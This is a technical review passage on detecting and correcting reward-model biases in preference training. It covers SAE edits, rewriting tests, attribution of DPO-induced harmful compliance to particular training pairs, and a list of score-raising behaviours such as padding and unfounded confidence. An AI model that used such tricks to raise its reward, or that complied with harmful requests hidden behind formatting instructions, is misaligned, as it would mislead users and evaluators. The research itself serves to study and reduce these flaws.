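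Sun and colleagues argue that SAEs are necessary because a simpler edit failed badly. That edit subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain activations from every response. But subtracting the same vector from both responses in a pair doesn't remove the difference between them. The edit reversed Skywork's bias, and the model scored 20.8% on the easy split and 81.5% on the hard one. A fairer comparison would remove only each activation's component along the formatting direction.

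### Changing the reward direction

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits w itself. It first trains a network similar to WIMHF's SAE on differences between chosen and rejected activations, but assigns some features to concepts in advance, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Training pushes the length feature to follow differences in word count, and uses responses rewritten to be longer or shorter to set its sign. Another feature absorbs what all the rewrites have in common.

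They then calculate C, the covariance between the activation h and the length feature z. Because the score is linear in h,

Cov(R, z) = w · C.

If w has no component along C, the score no longer rises or falls linearly with the length feature. The edit is therefore

w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C,

where λ = 1 removes the whole component. Liu, Miao and colleagues choose λ separately for each concept, with a limit on how much accuracy may fall on ordinary preference pairs.

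They also tried the edit with the feature's decoder vector in place of C. This amounts to removing the direct contribution f_i (w · d_i), so it tests the calculation at the start of this section. Across five reward models and three benchmarks, the decoder vector improved accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 for C. This is probably because other features also become active in long responses, and removing one feature's contribution leaves theirs in place, whereas C includes them. A small w · d_i for the length feature is thus poor evidence that length doesn't affect a reward model's scores.

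Combining edits for several concepts raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on the three benchmarks. These benchmarks focus on biases, so they are a weaker test of how much the edits hurt accuracy when the longer or more confident answer is better.

The gains are also weak evidence that the features match their names. Supervision raised the average correlation between features and the measured concepts from 0.26 to 0.55, which leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained. When Liu, Miao and colleagues dropped the training on natural differences, such as word counts, the correlation fell to 0.17, but the edits still improved accuracy on the three benchmarks by 7.1, 13.7 and 2.8 points.

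### Biases that a linear correction can't remove

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, test a similar correction without an SAE. They find a difference-of-means direction p for each bias, scaled to length 1, and remove the activation's component along it. For a linear score, this is the same as editing w:

w · (h − (p · h) p) = (w − (w · p) p) · h.

They applied it to five reward models, four of them recent and one older model based on DeBERTa.

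| Bias | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favours long answers, several newer models penalise them | Smaller gap between short and long correct answers |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer includes "I'm not entirely sure" | Smaller penalty in all five models |
| Position | Results vary by 2–28% with the position of the correct answer | Less variation in three models |
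| Agreeing with the user | Models prefer the user's wrong answer in 24–63% of cases | No improvement without a cost elsewhere |

The direction for length came from grade-school maths answers, where a response can grow from about 170 words to 480 and remain correct. It also worked on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, where DeBERTa's correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss because they allowed a drop of up to 5 points. That threshold is generous, since the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart.

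Even a bias that looks linear can overlap with something useful. Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from favouring answers that claim high confidence, in order to strengthen the correlation between stated confidence and correctness. The full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A half-strength correction left the second model's correlation unchanged.

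For agreement, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. If the model's score were the sum of separate terms for truth and for agreeing with the user, each with its own direction, removing the agreement direction should restore the correct answers whether the user was right or wrong. Instead, reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. They conclude that the model represents agreement along much the same direction as useful signals. Alternatively, agreement may involve several directions, and theirs may have captured only part of it.

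Liu, Miao and colleagues appear to have had more success. Claude Sonnet 5 gave lower sycophancy ratings to language models trained with their edited reward model (0.03 instead of 0.11 in one case). If these ratings mainly reflect flattery, the results are compatible, because a model can flatter less without getting better at telling when the user is wrong.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalise the style of particular language models. They measured how much more likely each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They class this bias as resistant to linear correction too, although their main text reports no attempt to correct it. The bias matters for data such as Dolci, where authorship decides many of the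 labels and a reward model could learn to recognise the author.

### Preference training through SAE features

A chatbot trained on preferences has no reward direction to read. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) instead restrict what preference training can change. They leave Gemma-2 unchanged and train a small adapter that can only strengthen or weaken SAE features at one layer. They train it on preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset using SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't compare against the starting model.

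A language model sorted the features by their descriptions into style features, such as punctuation and lists, and alignment features, such as honesty and safety. In the 2-billion-parameter model, style features rose from 19% to about 50% of active features, and alignment features fell from 23% to about 13%. In the 9-billion-parameter model, style features rose from 12% to about 42%, and alignment features fell from 19% to about 9%.

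Ferrao and colleagues describe this as suppressing alignment concepts in favour of style. But the shares add up to 100%, so a large rise in style lowers the other shares. If all the other features in the smaller model had shrunk equally to make room for style, the alignment share would have fallen to about 14%, close to what happened. In the larger model, it would have fallen to about 13%, but the actual share was lower, so the adapter does seem to have moved away from alignment features.

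They then cancelled the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the SimPO loss, which is lower when the model fits the preferences better.

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features cancelled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features cancelled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both cancelled | 5.45 | 4.10 |
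| New adapter, trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Cancelling the style changes undoes 58% of the improvement in the smaller model but only 21% in the larger one. The larger model keeps more than half of its improvement even when both the style and alignment changes are cancelled, so a large part of what its adapter learned was neither. The features it strengthened most include ones for French instructions, medical statistics and software licences, which are hard to relate to what people prefer.

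In the last row, a 9B adapter that can't change style features reaches almost the same loss by other means, so style was a convenient way to fit the preferences but not a necessary one. The sorting is also uncertain because it relies on automatic descriptions, which in SteerRM missed what some formatting features responded to. Ferrao and colleagues report that style still matters more under pessimistic assumptions about sorting errors.

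The adapters also damaged the models badly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Training without style features raised it only to 5.6%. Its score on grade-school maths fell from 76% to 0%, while a version fully trained with SimPO scored 78%. The adapter and ordinary preference training reached similarly low losses, but probably in different ways, so the features the adapter used may not be the ones that ordinary training changes.

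## Testing a concept by editing the response

A regression can show that responses with bold headings win more often, but not that the headings cause them to win. A more direct test is to remove the headings, keep everything else the same and see whether the verdict changes. Most researchers run this test on a reward model because it can score thousands of edited responses inexpensively.

### A response and its edited twin

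Let y₁ be a response that shows a concept, and let y₀ be its twin, identical except that the concept is missing. The effect of the concept is the average difference between their scores:

effect = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)],

where x is the prompt and R is the reward model's score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, take this definition from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

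Suppose a reward model gives the bulleted answer about Rome a score of 3.1 and the prose answer 0.7. Without its bold headings, the bulleted answer scores 2.8, so the headings' effect for this response is 0.3. The gap between the two answers shrinks from 2.4 to 2.1, and the predicted chance that the bulleted answer wins falls only from 92% to 89%.

The average depends on which responses we edit. Removing headings from answers that have them can have a different effect from adding headings to answers that don't, perhaps because headings suit a travel guide but not a two-sentence reply. Reber and colleagues find that such differences can be large. The instruction to the editor also affects which concept we test. For example, an editor could remove only the bold type from the Rome answer or delete the headings altogether, which would also make the answer shorter.

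### Rewriting twice

Deleting bold type is easy, but a concept such as optimism runs through a whole response, so researchers change it by asking a language model to rewrite the text. Even when they tell the model to change nothing else, it often corrects typos or alters the tone.

Suppose a language model removes the headings from the Rome answer but also smooths some clumsy sentences, and the smoothing adds 0.5 to the score. The rewrite scores 3.3 instead of 2.8. Since the original scored 3.1, we would wrongly conclude that the headings had lowered the score by 0.2.

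RATE corrects for this by asking the language model to rewrite its own rewrite and put the headings back. The result has both headings and smooth sentences, and scores 3.6. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.3, which is the correct effect. In general, if y′ is the rewrite of a response and y″ is the rewrite of y′, the estimate for one response is

- R(x, y″) − R(x, y′) if the original has the concept;
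- R(x, y′) − R(x, y″) if the original lacks it.

RATE averages these estimates over all responses.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature that should have almost no effect, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, whereas RATE compares the two rewrites and gives an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

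RATE is guaranteed to give the right average only if the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the concept, and if their influence on the score adds to the concept's own. The typo corrections meet the first condition because GPT-4o makes them in both directions. But if adding headings always adds 20 words and removing them always removes 20, the two rewrites still differ in length, and RATE includes the effect of those words in its estimate for headings. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) avoids rewriting by holding formatting-related neurons at their median values, though this only works when the judge is a model.

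On real reward models, Reber and colleagues compared RATE with the difference in average score between responses with and without a concept. The simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from other differences between long and short responses. However, their length rewrites were meant to change only length. A small effect therefore shows that padding has little effect on the score, but the extra information that longer answers often contain might still raise it.

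### Finding features and then editing them out

RATE requires a researcher to name the concept. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) adds an automatic search for features. The method was developed for text classifiers, which assign labels to texts. Its main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. Qwen3-32B then checks that the code matches the description. Defining features in code removes much of the uncertainty about what they measure, but it rules out concepts that code can't easily detect, such as irrelevance to the prompt.

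UNMASK validates the patterns by running the code on 5,000 examples. It keeps patterns that are associated with one of the labels both in 70% of the data and in the remaining 30%. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored best on strength of association, coverage and precision.

The last stage tests whether a trained model, called the target model, relies on these patterns. GPT-4o edits a pattern out of an example in a way meant to keep the correct label the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited example without being shown the intended answer. If the label is unchanged, UNMASK measures how much the edit lowers the target model's probability for the label associated with the pattern. The target model counts as relying on the pattern if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and is statistically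 significant.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. Both learned from the same data, so the presence of an association in the data evidently doesn't determine whether a model will use it.

The pattern with the strongest association, an odds ratio of 10, failed the test in both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as further evidence that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the pattern. But this pattern had only 27 edited examples, and its average drop of 7.4 points was nearly as large as the 7.9 points for negation, which passed with 421 examples. With so few edits, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

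A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from MNLI and a dataset of online comments. Of these, 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each drop as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

Keeping the label fixed also limits what the test can show. When GPT-4o removed words such as "terrible" from film reviews but kept the reviews negative, the classifier's probabilities changed by less than 1 point on average. The classifier may still have relied on negativity, because the rest of the review expressed it. Similarly, removing "I'm sorry" from a refusal tests only whether the apology matters, because the response still refuses.

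### What UNMASK found in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery and validation stages to RewardBench 2, treating its six subsets separately. These are some of the patterns that passed:

| Subset | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
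| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Maths | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

The odds of being the rejected response are 6.4 times as high for responses over 300 words as for shorter ones. None of the 95 candidates passed in the sixth subset, which tests precise instruction following.

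These results are only associations between texts and labels, because Ravuru and Srivastava ran discovery and validation without a target model. They nevertheless describe the results as recovering known biases of reward models. In the Focus subset, long responses are usually rejected, so a reward model that favoured length would do badly there. The Safety results may simply reflect correct labels, since refusing to reveal personal information is often right. In the Ties subset, the names of Harry Potter houses are associated with chosen responses (odds ratio 3.6), which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to noise from one topic. Validating on the held-out data can't expose such a quirk, just as the split-half check on Dolci couldn't.

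Running the last stage on a reward model would require edits that don't change a response's quality. Unchanged quality is harder to check than an unchanged MNLI label, because people may disagree about whether a response without its headings is still as good.

### Explanations that pass an editing test

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to train a language model to explain a reward model's scores. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses and proposes specific behaviours that might account for the higher score, such as "answers the question before giving context". It first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations.

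For each proposed behaviour, another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. He and colleagues then pair explanations that passed with ones that didn't, and train the explainer on these pairs with DPO.

For the reward model FsfairX, this training raised the share of one explainer's explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. GPT-4o reached 36%. Across three reward models, the best explainers reached 41–48%, so more than half of their explanations failed. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass.

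Requiring both edits to work guards against some side effects. If the editor always improves the prose, additions will look more successful, but removals will look less so. The requirement doesn't guard against side effects that reverse with the edit, such as changes in length, or against other unintended changes in a particular edit. In one published example, the proposed behaviour is asking the user which type of wave they mean. The lower-scoring response ends with an odd question about waves on the moon, which the editor replaces with the clarifying question. The score rises by 2.5, but some of the gain could come from removing the odd question. Removing a similar request from the higher-scoring response lowers its score by only 0.3.

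### Six ways to raise a score

He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. After testing and grouping the explanations, they reported six behaviours that might raise a score without improving the answer. They illustrated each behaviour by editing the same answer to a question about a model's performance, "You can expect around 70% accuracy".

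| Behaviour | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the answer in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal words, such as "anticipate" |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats the previous accuracy from the question |
| Scope broadening | Mentions other measures that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
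| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80–90% |

Whether each behaviour is a bias depends on the case. A justified confidence level is useful, but nothing in the question supports the 80–90% in this example.

To make the reward models less sensitive to these behaviours, He and colleagues had GPT-4o add them to rejected responses and left the chosen responses unchanged. They fine-tuned each reward model on these pairs and compared it with a copy trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows scores on two tests of resistance to bias.

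| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

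The edited data helped FsfairX and RM-Mistral, but ordinary data produced 60–70% of the gain on RewardHackBench. For Skywork, the edited data beat ordinary data by at most 0.4 points, too small a difference to show that the edits mattered. Scores on JudgeBench, a general test, stayed within 2 points of the original scores.

It isn't clear that the improvement came from reduced sensitivity to the six behaviours. Several of them concern style, yet none of the three models did better in RewardHackBench's style category with the edited data than with ordinary data. The edited data's largest advantage was on sycophancy, about 6 points for both FsfairX and RM-Mistral. He and colleagues could test the explanation more directly by adding each behaviour to new responses and checking whether it still raises the retrained model's score.

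### When the judge is a person

A change in a reward model's score after an edit shows what that model responds to, which may differ from what influenced the annotators. If good answers often had headings, the model could have learned to reward headings even though no annotator cared about them.

Testing how an edit affects people's preferences requires new labels, because nobody has judged the edited responses. Detecting a small effect requires many labels. If people prefer the version with headings 60% of the time, a study needs about 190 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. At 55%, it needs about 780.

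Showing people the two versions side by side could also exaggerate the effect, because the headings would be the only visible difference. Researchers could instead show some people the original Rome pair and others the same pair without the headings, then compare how often each group prefers the bulleted answer. This is closer to the choice the original reader faced.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people, reward models and LLM judges chose between pairs of responses. For structure, jargon and length, it created the pairs with RATE's rewriting procedure, using 100 short questions from LMArena. Reward models favoured vagueness and jargon much more than people did, with gaps of over 50%, while the gap for structure, such as lists, was only about 15%. An effect of headings on a reward model is therefore more likely to hold for people than an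 effect of jargon. LLM judges are not a safe substitute for people either, as their choices also differed from people's, most of all on length and vagueness.

The same approach could help explain why answers that mention sustainability lose in Community Alignment. In the example of the beginner's website, researchers could replace the environmental opening with an equally irrelevant one, perhaps about the history of typography. If new annotators rejected both versions equally often, irrelevance would be the better explanation. If they rejected the environmental version more often, they would probably be reacting partly to the topic itself. The new annotators would need to resemble the original ones in country and politics, because reactions to sustainability differed by both.

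## Testing a hypothesis by removing the concept from training

Editing a response can show how a judge reacts to a concept, but not whether a model trained on the judge's choices will learn the concept. To test that, researchers change the training so that the concept no longer helps explain the labels, train the model again and compare the two versions. If pairs that reward flattery make a model flatter its users, the second version should flatter them less and otherwise behave much the same.

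Two other models help interpret the comparison. The model before preference training shows how much of the behaviour was already there. A model trained after an equally large random change to the data, such as dropping the same number of random pairs, shows how much the behaviour would have changed without targeting the concept.

### Subtracting one concept from the reward

Bhalla and colleagues start from the closed-form solution for preference training, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(R/β) and then rescales. The solution follows from the objective in a few steps. For one prompt, training looks for the probabilities π that maximise

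Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where y runs over all possible responses. The first sum is the average reward, and the second measures the drift from the starting model. Now define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for R gives R(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π*(y)).

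Training can't change the first term. The sum in the second term is zero if π and π* are identical, and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is π*.

If the reward is a sum of one term per concept, exp(R/β) is a product of one factor per concept. Subtracting the term for an unwanted concept removes its factor and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose the starting model uses a list in 20% of its answers about Rome and mentions emissions in 30%. The reward is +2 for a list and −1 for mentioning emissions, and β is 1. The table compares a model that mentions emissions independently of whether it uses a list with one that mentions them only in prose answers.

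| Starting model | Share of answers that | Before training | Full reward | Emissions term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and emissions independent | use a list | 20% | 65% | 65% |
| | mention emissions | 30% | 14% | 30% |
| Emissions only in prose | use a list | 20% | 71% | 65% |
| | mention emissions | 30% | 5% | 13% |

In the independent case, removing the term brings emissions back to exactly 30% and doesn't affect lists. In the other case, emissions are still only 13% because rewarding lists makes prose rarer. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that the penalty on emissions was still there. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes independent concepts, and several of their experiments test what happens when the assumption fails.

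### Four ways to remove a concept

The most direct method is reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the concept from the reward. The score s could come from a linear probe, an SAE feature or a difference-of-means direction. In DPO, the model's predicted chance that the chosen response wins becomes

σ(β · Δ + λ · Δs).

Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Δs is the chosen response's concept score minus the rejected one's, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The training pressure from a pair is proportional to 1 minus the predicted chance that the chosen response is preferred. At the start, Δ is 0, so ordinary DPO predicts 50% and the pressure is 0.5. With the correction, if λ · Δs is 2, the prediction starts at 88% and the pressure falls to 0.12. The model learns less from the pair because the concept already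 explains most of the label.

The extra term works like the length control in WIMHF's regression, except that the researcher chooses λ instead of estimating it from the labels. Training discourages the concept if λ is too large and promotes it if λ is negative.

Inoculation prompting has a similar effect by adding an instruction to the prompt during training. To keep a model from becoming too formal, Bhalla and colleagues ask for a very formal register whenever the model trains on a chosen response. This instruction makes formal responses likely without any change to the model's weights. The instruction is left out at test time, when ideally the model's responses are not overly formal.

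With activation steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations during training instead of using the instruction. They steer towards the concept they want the model not to learn, so that training doesn't have to change the weights to account for it, and they stop steering after training.

Data filtering removes the pairs that contain the concept, or only the words and tokens that do. It needs no assumption about how a concept affects the model's probabilities, but it discards whatever else the model could have learned from them. Reversing the labels is a stronger change because it turns evidence for a concept into evidence against it.

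### Reversing labels on LMArena

Movva and colleagues tried label reversal on LMArena, whose users tend to vote against refusals, including correct ones. They took up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They then trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the modified data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

With the original labels, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, where guessing gives 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Swapping 1,000 labels raised its accuracy on these questions to 46.2%, while its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the margin of error of the original. The two LMArena releases in the study contain about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small share of the labels had a large effect.

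Swapping removes 1,000 votes against refusals but also adds 1,000 votes for them. The added votes could account for much of the improvement even if the original ones had done little harm. Deleting the same pairs instead of swapping them would separate the two effects. The benchmark may also reward refusals too readily. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic words are far more common in the chosen responses of the benchmark's safety subset, so a reward model that learned only to score apologies highly could do well there. It would help to know how the new reward model scores needless refusals and how a chatbot trained with it behaves.

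The same votes affect how people rank chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training pairs

Movva and colleagues started with a concept in the data, but Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, started with a change in the model and looked for the pairs that caused it. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its preference data and its checkpoints from before and after DPO. For each prompt, the developers had collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and asked GPT-4o to grade them. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and another response, picked at random, became the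 rejected one. This produced 378,341 pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri represent changes in behaviour and training pairs in the same way. Let h(y) be the SFT model's average activation over the tokens of response y, given its prompt. Then

v_behaviour = h(DPO model's response) − h(SFT model's response),

v_pair = h(chosen response) − h(rejected response).

They score a pair by the cosine similarity of these two vectors. A score near 1 means the pair differs in the same direction as the model's behaviour changed, and a negative score means it differs in the opposite direction.

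To look for unexpected changes, they calculated these similarities for random samples of prompts and pairs, grouped the results and read examples from each group. One group contained pairs that favour bold text, and DPO had in fact raised the number of bold markers per response from about 1.1 to 6.1. Another group favoured longer replies to greetings, and those replies had grown from about 20 tokens to 34.

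A third group was more worrying. After DPO, the model was more willing to comply with harmful requests when the prompt also contained a harmless formatting instruction. It complied in 7.6% of responses to such prompts but still nearly always refused the same requests without the instruction. The SFT model nearly always refused in both cases. Standard safety tests would probably miss this problem because they usually present harmful requests on their own.

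To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors for 150 prompts that got harmful responses only from the DPO model and only when the instruction was added. They call this average a probing vector, although it is a difference of means, not a trained classifier. Adding it to the SFT model's activations raised the rate of harmful responses to similar prompts from 0% to 29%, so the direction affects the behaviour.

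### Retraining without the suspected pairs

Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs by their similarity to the probing vector. They then removed the top pairs or swapped their labels, and repeated the DPO training from the SFT model. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with a gradient method called LESS and with an LLM judge. LESS estimates how training on each pair would change the model's weights, and whether that change would make the harmful responses more likely. The judge rates how much more toxic the chosen response is than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on 120 test prompts, with 100 responses to each. Training on the unchanged data gave 7.6%.

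| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Probing vector | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| LLM judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs closest to the probing vector cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their labels cut them by 78%. However, swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also cut them by 35%, perhaps because label noise weakens everything the model learns from DPO. Compared with this random swap, the reductions are 57% for removal and 67% for swapping. These effects are still large and are good evidence that the selected pairs contributed to the behaviour.

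The evidence that the probing vector is better than the other rankings is weaker. The probing vector gave the lowest rates when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternatives did better when 3,000 were removed. Rates after random removal ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, even though the reported margins of error are only about half a percentage point. Those margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs. A gap of a few tenths of a point, such as 2.9% against 3.1%, is therefore weak evidence about which ranking is better.

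The judge's result is also the easiest to interpret as a test of a concept hypothesis, because its ranking follows a stated rule. Removing the 3,000 pairs (0.8% of the data) in which the chosen response was most clearly more toxic than the rejected one cut harmful responses by 54%. When Xiao and Aranguri read the pairs at the top of the rankings, they found harmful requests where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o's grades apparently favoured compliance in these cases.

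It is less clear why the behaviour depends on an instruction about format. Xiao and Aranguri also tried a judge that rated toxicity and instruction-following together. It did better than the toxicity judge in three of the six conditions and worse in the other three, although they concluded that it generally did worse. The harmful pairs may matter most when they also contain formatting instructions, but these results don't establish this.

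Removing pairs had little effect on other abilities. After 30,000 pairs were removed using the probing vector, scores on maths and instruction-following stayed within the margin of error. Refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, which is close to the margin. Swapping 30,000 labels lowered the maths score from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised refusals of safe prompts to 11.2%. Random swaps did almost the same damage (68.5% and 10.8%), so the damage seems to come from reversing many labels rather than these particular ones.

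### Cost and source models

Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking all the pairs costs $30 with the probing vector, $320 with gradients and $500 with the LLM judge. The $30 excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, they generated 8,000 prompts and used two models, each with and without the added instruction. They sampled 100 responses per prompt in each of these four setups, and an LLM judge rated the toxicity of all 3.2 million responses. If each rating cost as much as in the $500 ranking, which covers about 757,000 responses, these ratings alone would have cost about $2,100. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge didn't need them. The probing vector is therefore cheap to apply to another dataset once it exists, but probably not the cheapest way to investigate a new behaviour.

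They also asked which of the 20 language models had written the suspicious responses. For each ranking, they found the four models whose chosen responses were most over-represented among the top 3,000 pairs, and removed every pair containing a response from any of them. The best version, which compared pairs with each of the 150 behaviour vectors instead of their average, reduced harmful responses by 85%, to 1.2%.

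This result helps a developer decide which models to sample from, but it is an imprecise test of the hypothesis. The four models wrote about a quarter of all the chosen responses, and fewer than 2% of these were among the top 3,000 pairs, so most of the data removed for retraining was not suspicious. Removing four other models with a similar number of responses would show how much of the 85% depends on which models are removed.

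Most of this evidence concerns one behaviour in one model. Xiao and Aranguri saw the same behaviour in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, where 25% of responses were harmful, but they retrained only the smaller model. They also searched for unexpected changes in Olmo 3 7B and found harmful role-play prompts on which DPO raised the rate of harmful responses from 39.3% to 70.0%. Bhalla and colleagues similarly found that safeguards were lost after DPO on Dolci, though the two studies aren't fully independent because Aranguri worked on both.

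### Removing traits that researchers planted

In real data, nobody knows for certain which pairs caused a behaviour, so Bhalla and colleagues also planted five traits: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and bringing up goblins. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of Dolci's SFT responses to show it. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones written by GPT-4.1-mini, each with a chosen response that shows the trait and a neutral rejected response. They changed the SFT data too because it is hard to teach a trait with DPO if the model almost never shows it beforehand.

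The training worked as intended. In the goblin experiment, the model mentioned goblins in 50% of its responses on OLMES, a suite of capability tests. Another model, trained to be formal, began its answer to a programming question with "Indubitably". After reward shaping, the answer to the same question began with "Certainly!"

Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting all reduced the traits substantially, though the amount varied by trait. Filtering individual tokens worked less well for the broader traits. That makes sense, because deleting the word "goblin" removes most of the goblin signal, while overconfidence can be spread across a whole answer. Bhalla and colleagues didn't filter whole pairs here, because that would only have removed the pairs they had added.

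These experiments show that the methods can work under favourable conditions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote matched examples with and without each trait, which gave unusually clean directions. The directions classified new examples with F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 means no errors. However, a direction that detects a trait well may be poor at producing it. The direction for avoiding conflict had an F1 of 0.97, but steering with it scored only 0.20 out of 2 on a combined measure of showing the trait, following the instruction and writing fluently. Steering for overconfidence scored 1.58. A researcher who tests a hypothesis by steering could therefore get a negative result just because the direction was hard to steer with.

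### Targeting one kind of formatting

Formatting allows a more realistic test because a text search can count it exactly. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and tried to stop it from learning one of five habits: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes. They measured the result as

recovery = (rate after DPO − rate after the intervention) / (rate after DPO − rate after SFT).

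If 20% of answers contain bold text after SFT, 60% after ordinary DPO and 30% after an intervention, then the intervention cancelled 30 of the 40 percentage points that DPO added, a recovery of 75%. A recovery of 100% means that the intervention cancelled the whole increase.

Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest reductions in formatting and generally preserved the scores on OLMES. But this comparison measured how far the other four habits fell when an intervention targeted one of the five. That measure suits a developer who wants plainer answers overall, but not someone testing a hypothesis about bold text, because it counts side effects on other habits as success.

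Bhalla and colleagues then separated the effects on the target habit from those on the other habits. Every method had strong side effects. Linear probes trained to detect one habit behaved more like general formatting detectors, so removing what they flagged also reduced the other habits. SAE features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall.

Feature splitting could explain both results. If an SAE has one feature for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX, a researcher who uses only the first will not affect tables but will also miss some of the bold text. Combining all the bold-text features might improve the reduction without making the method less selective.

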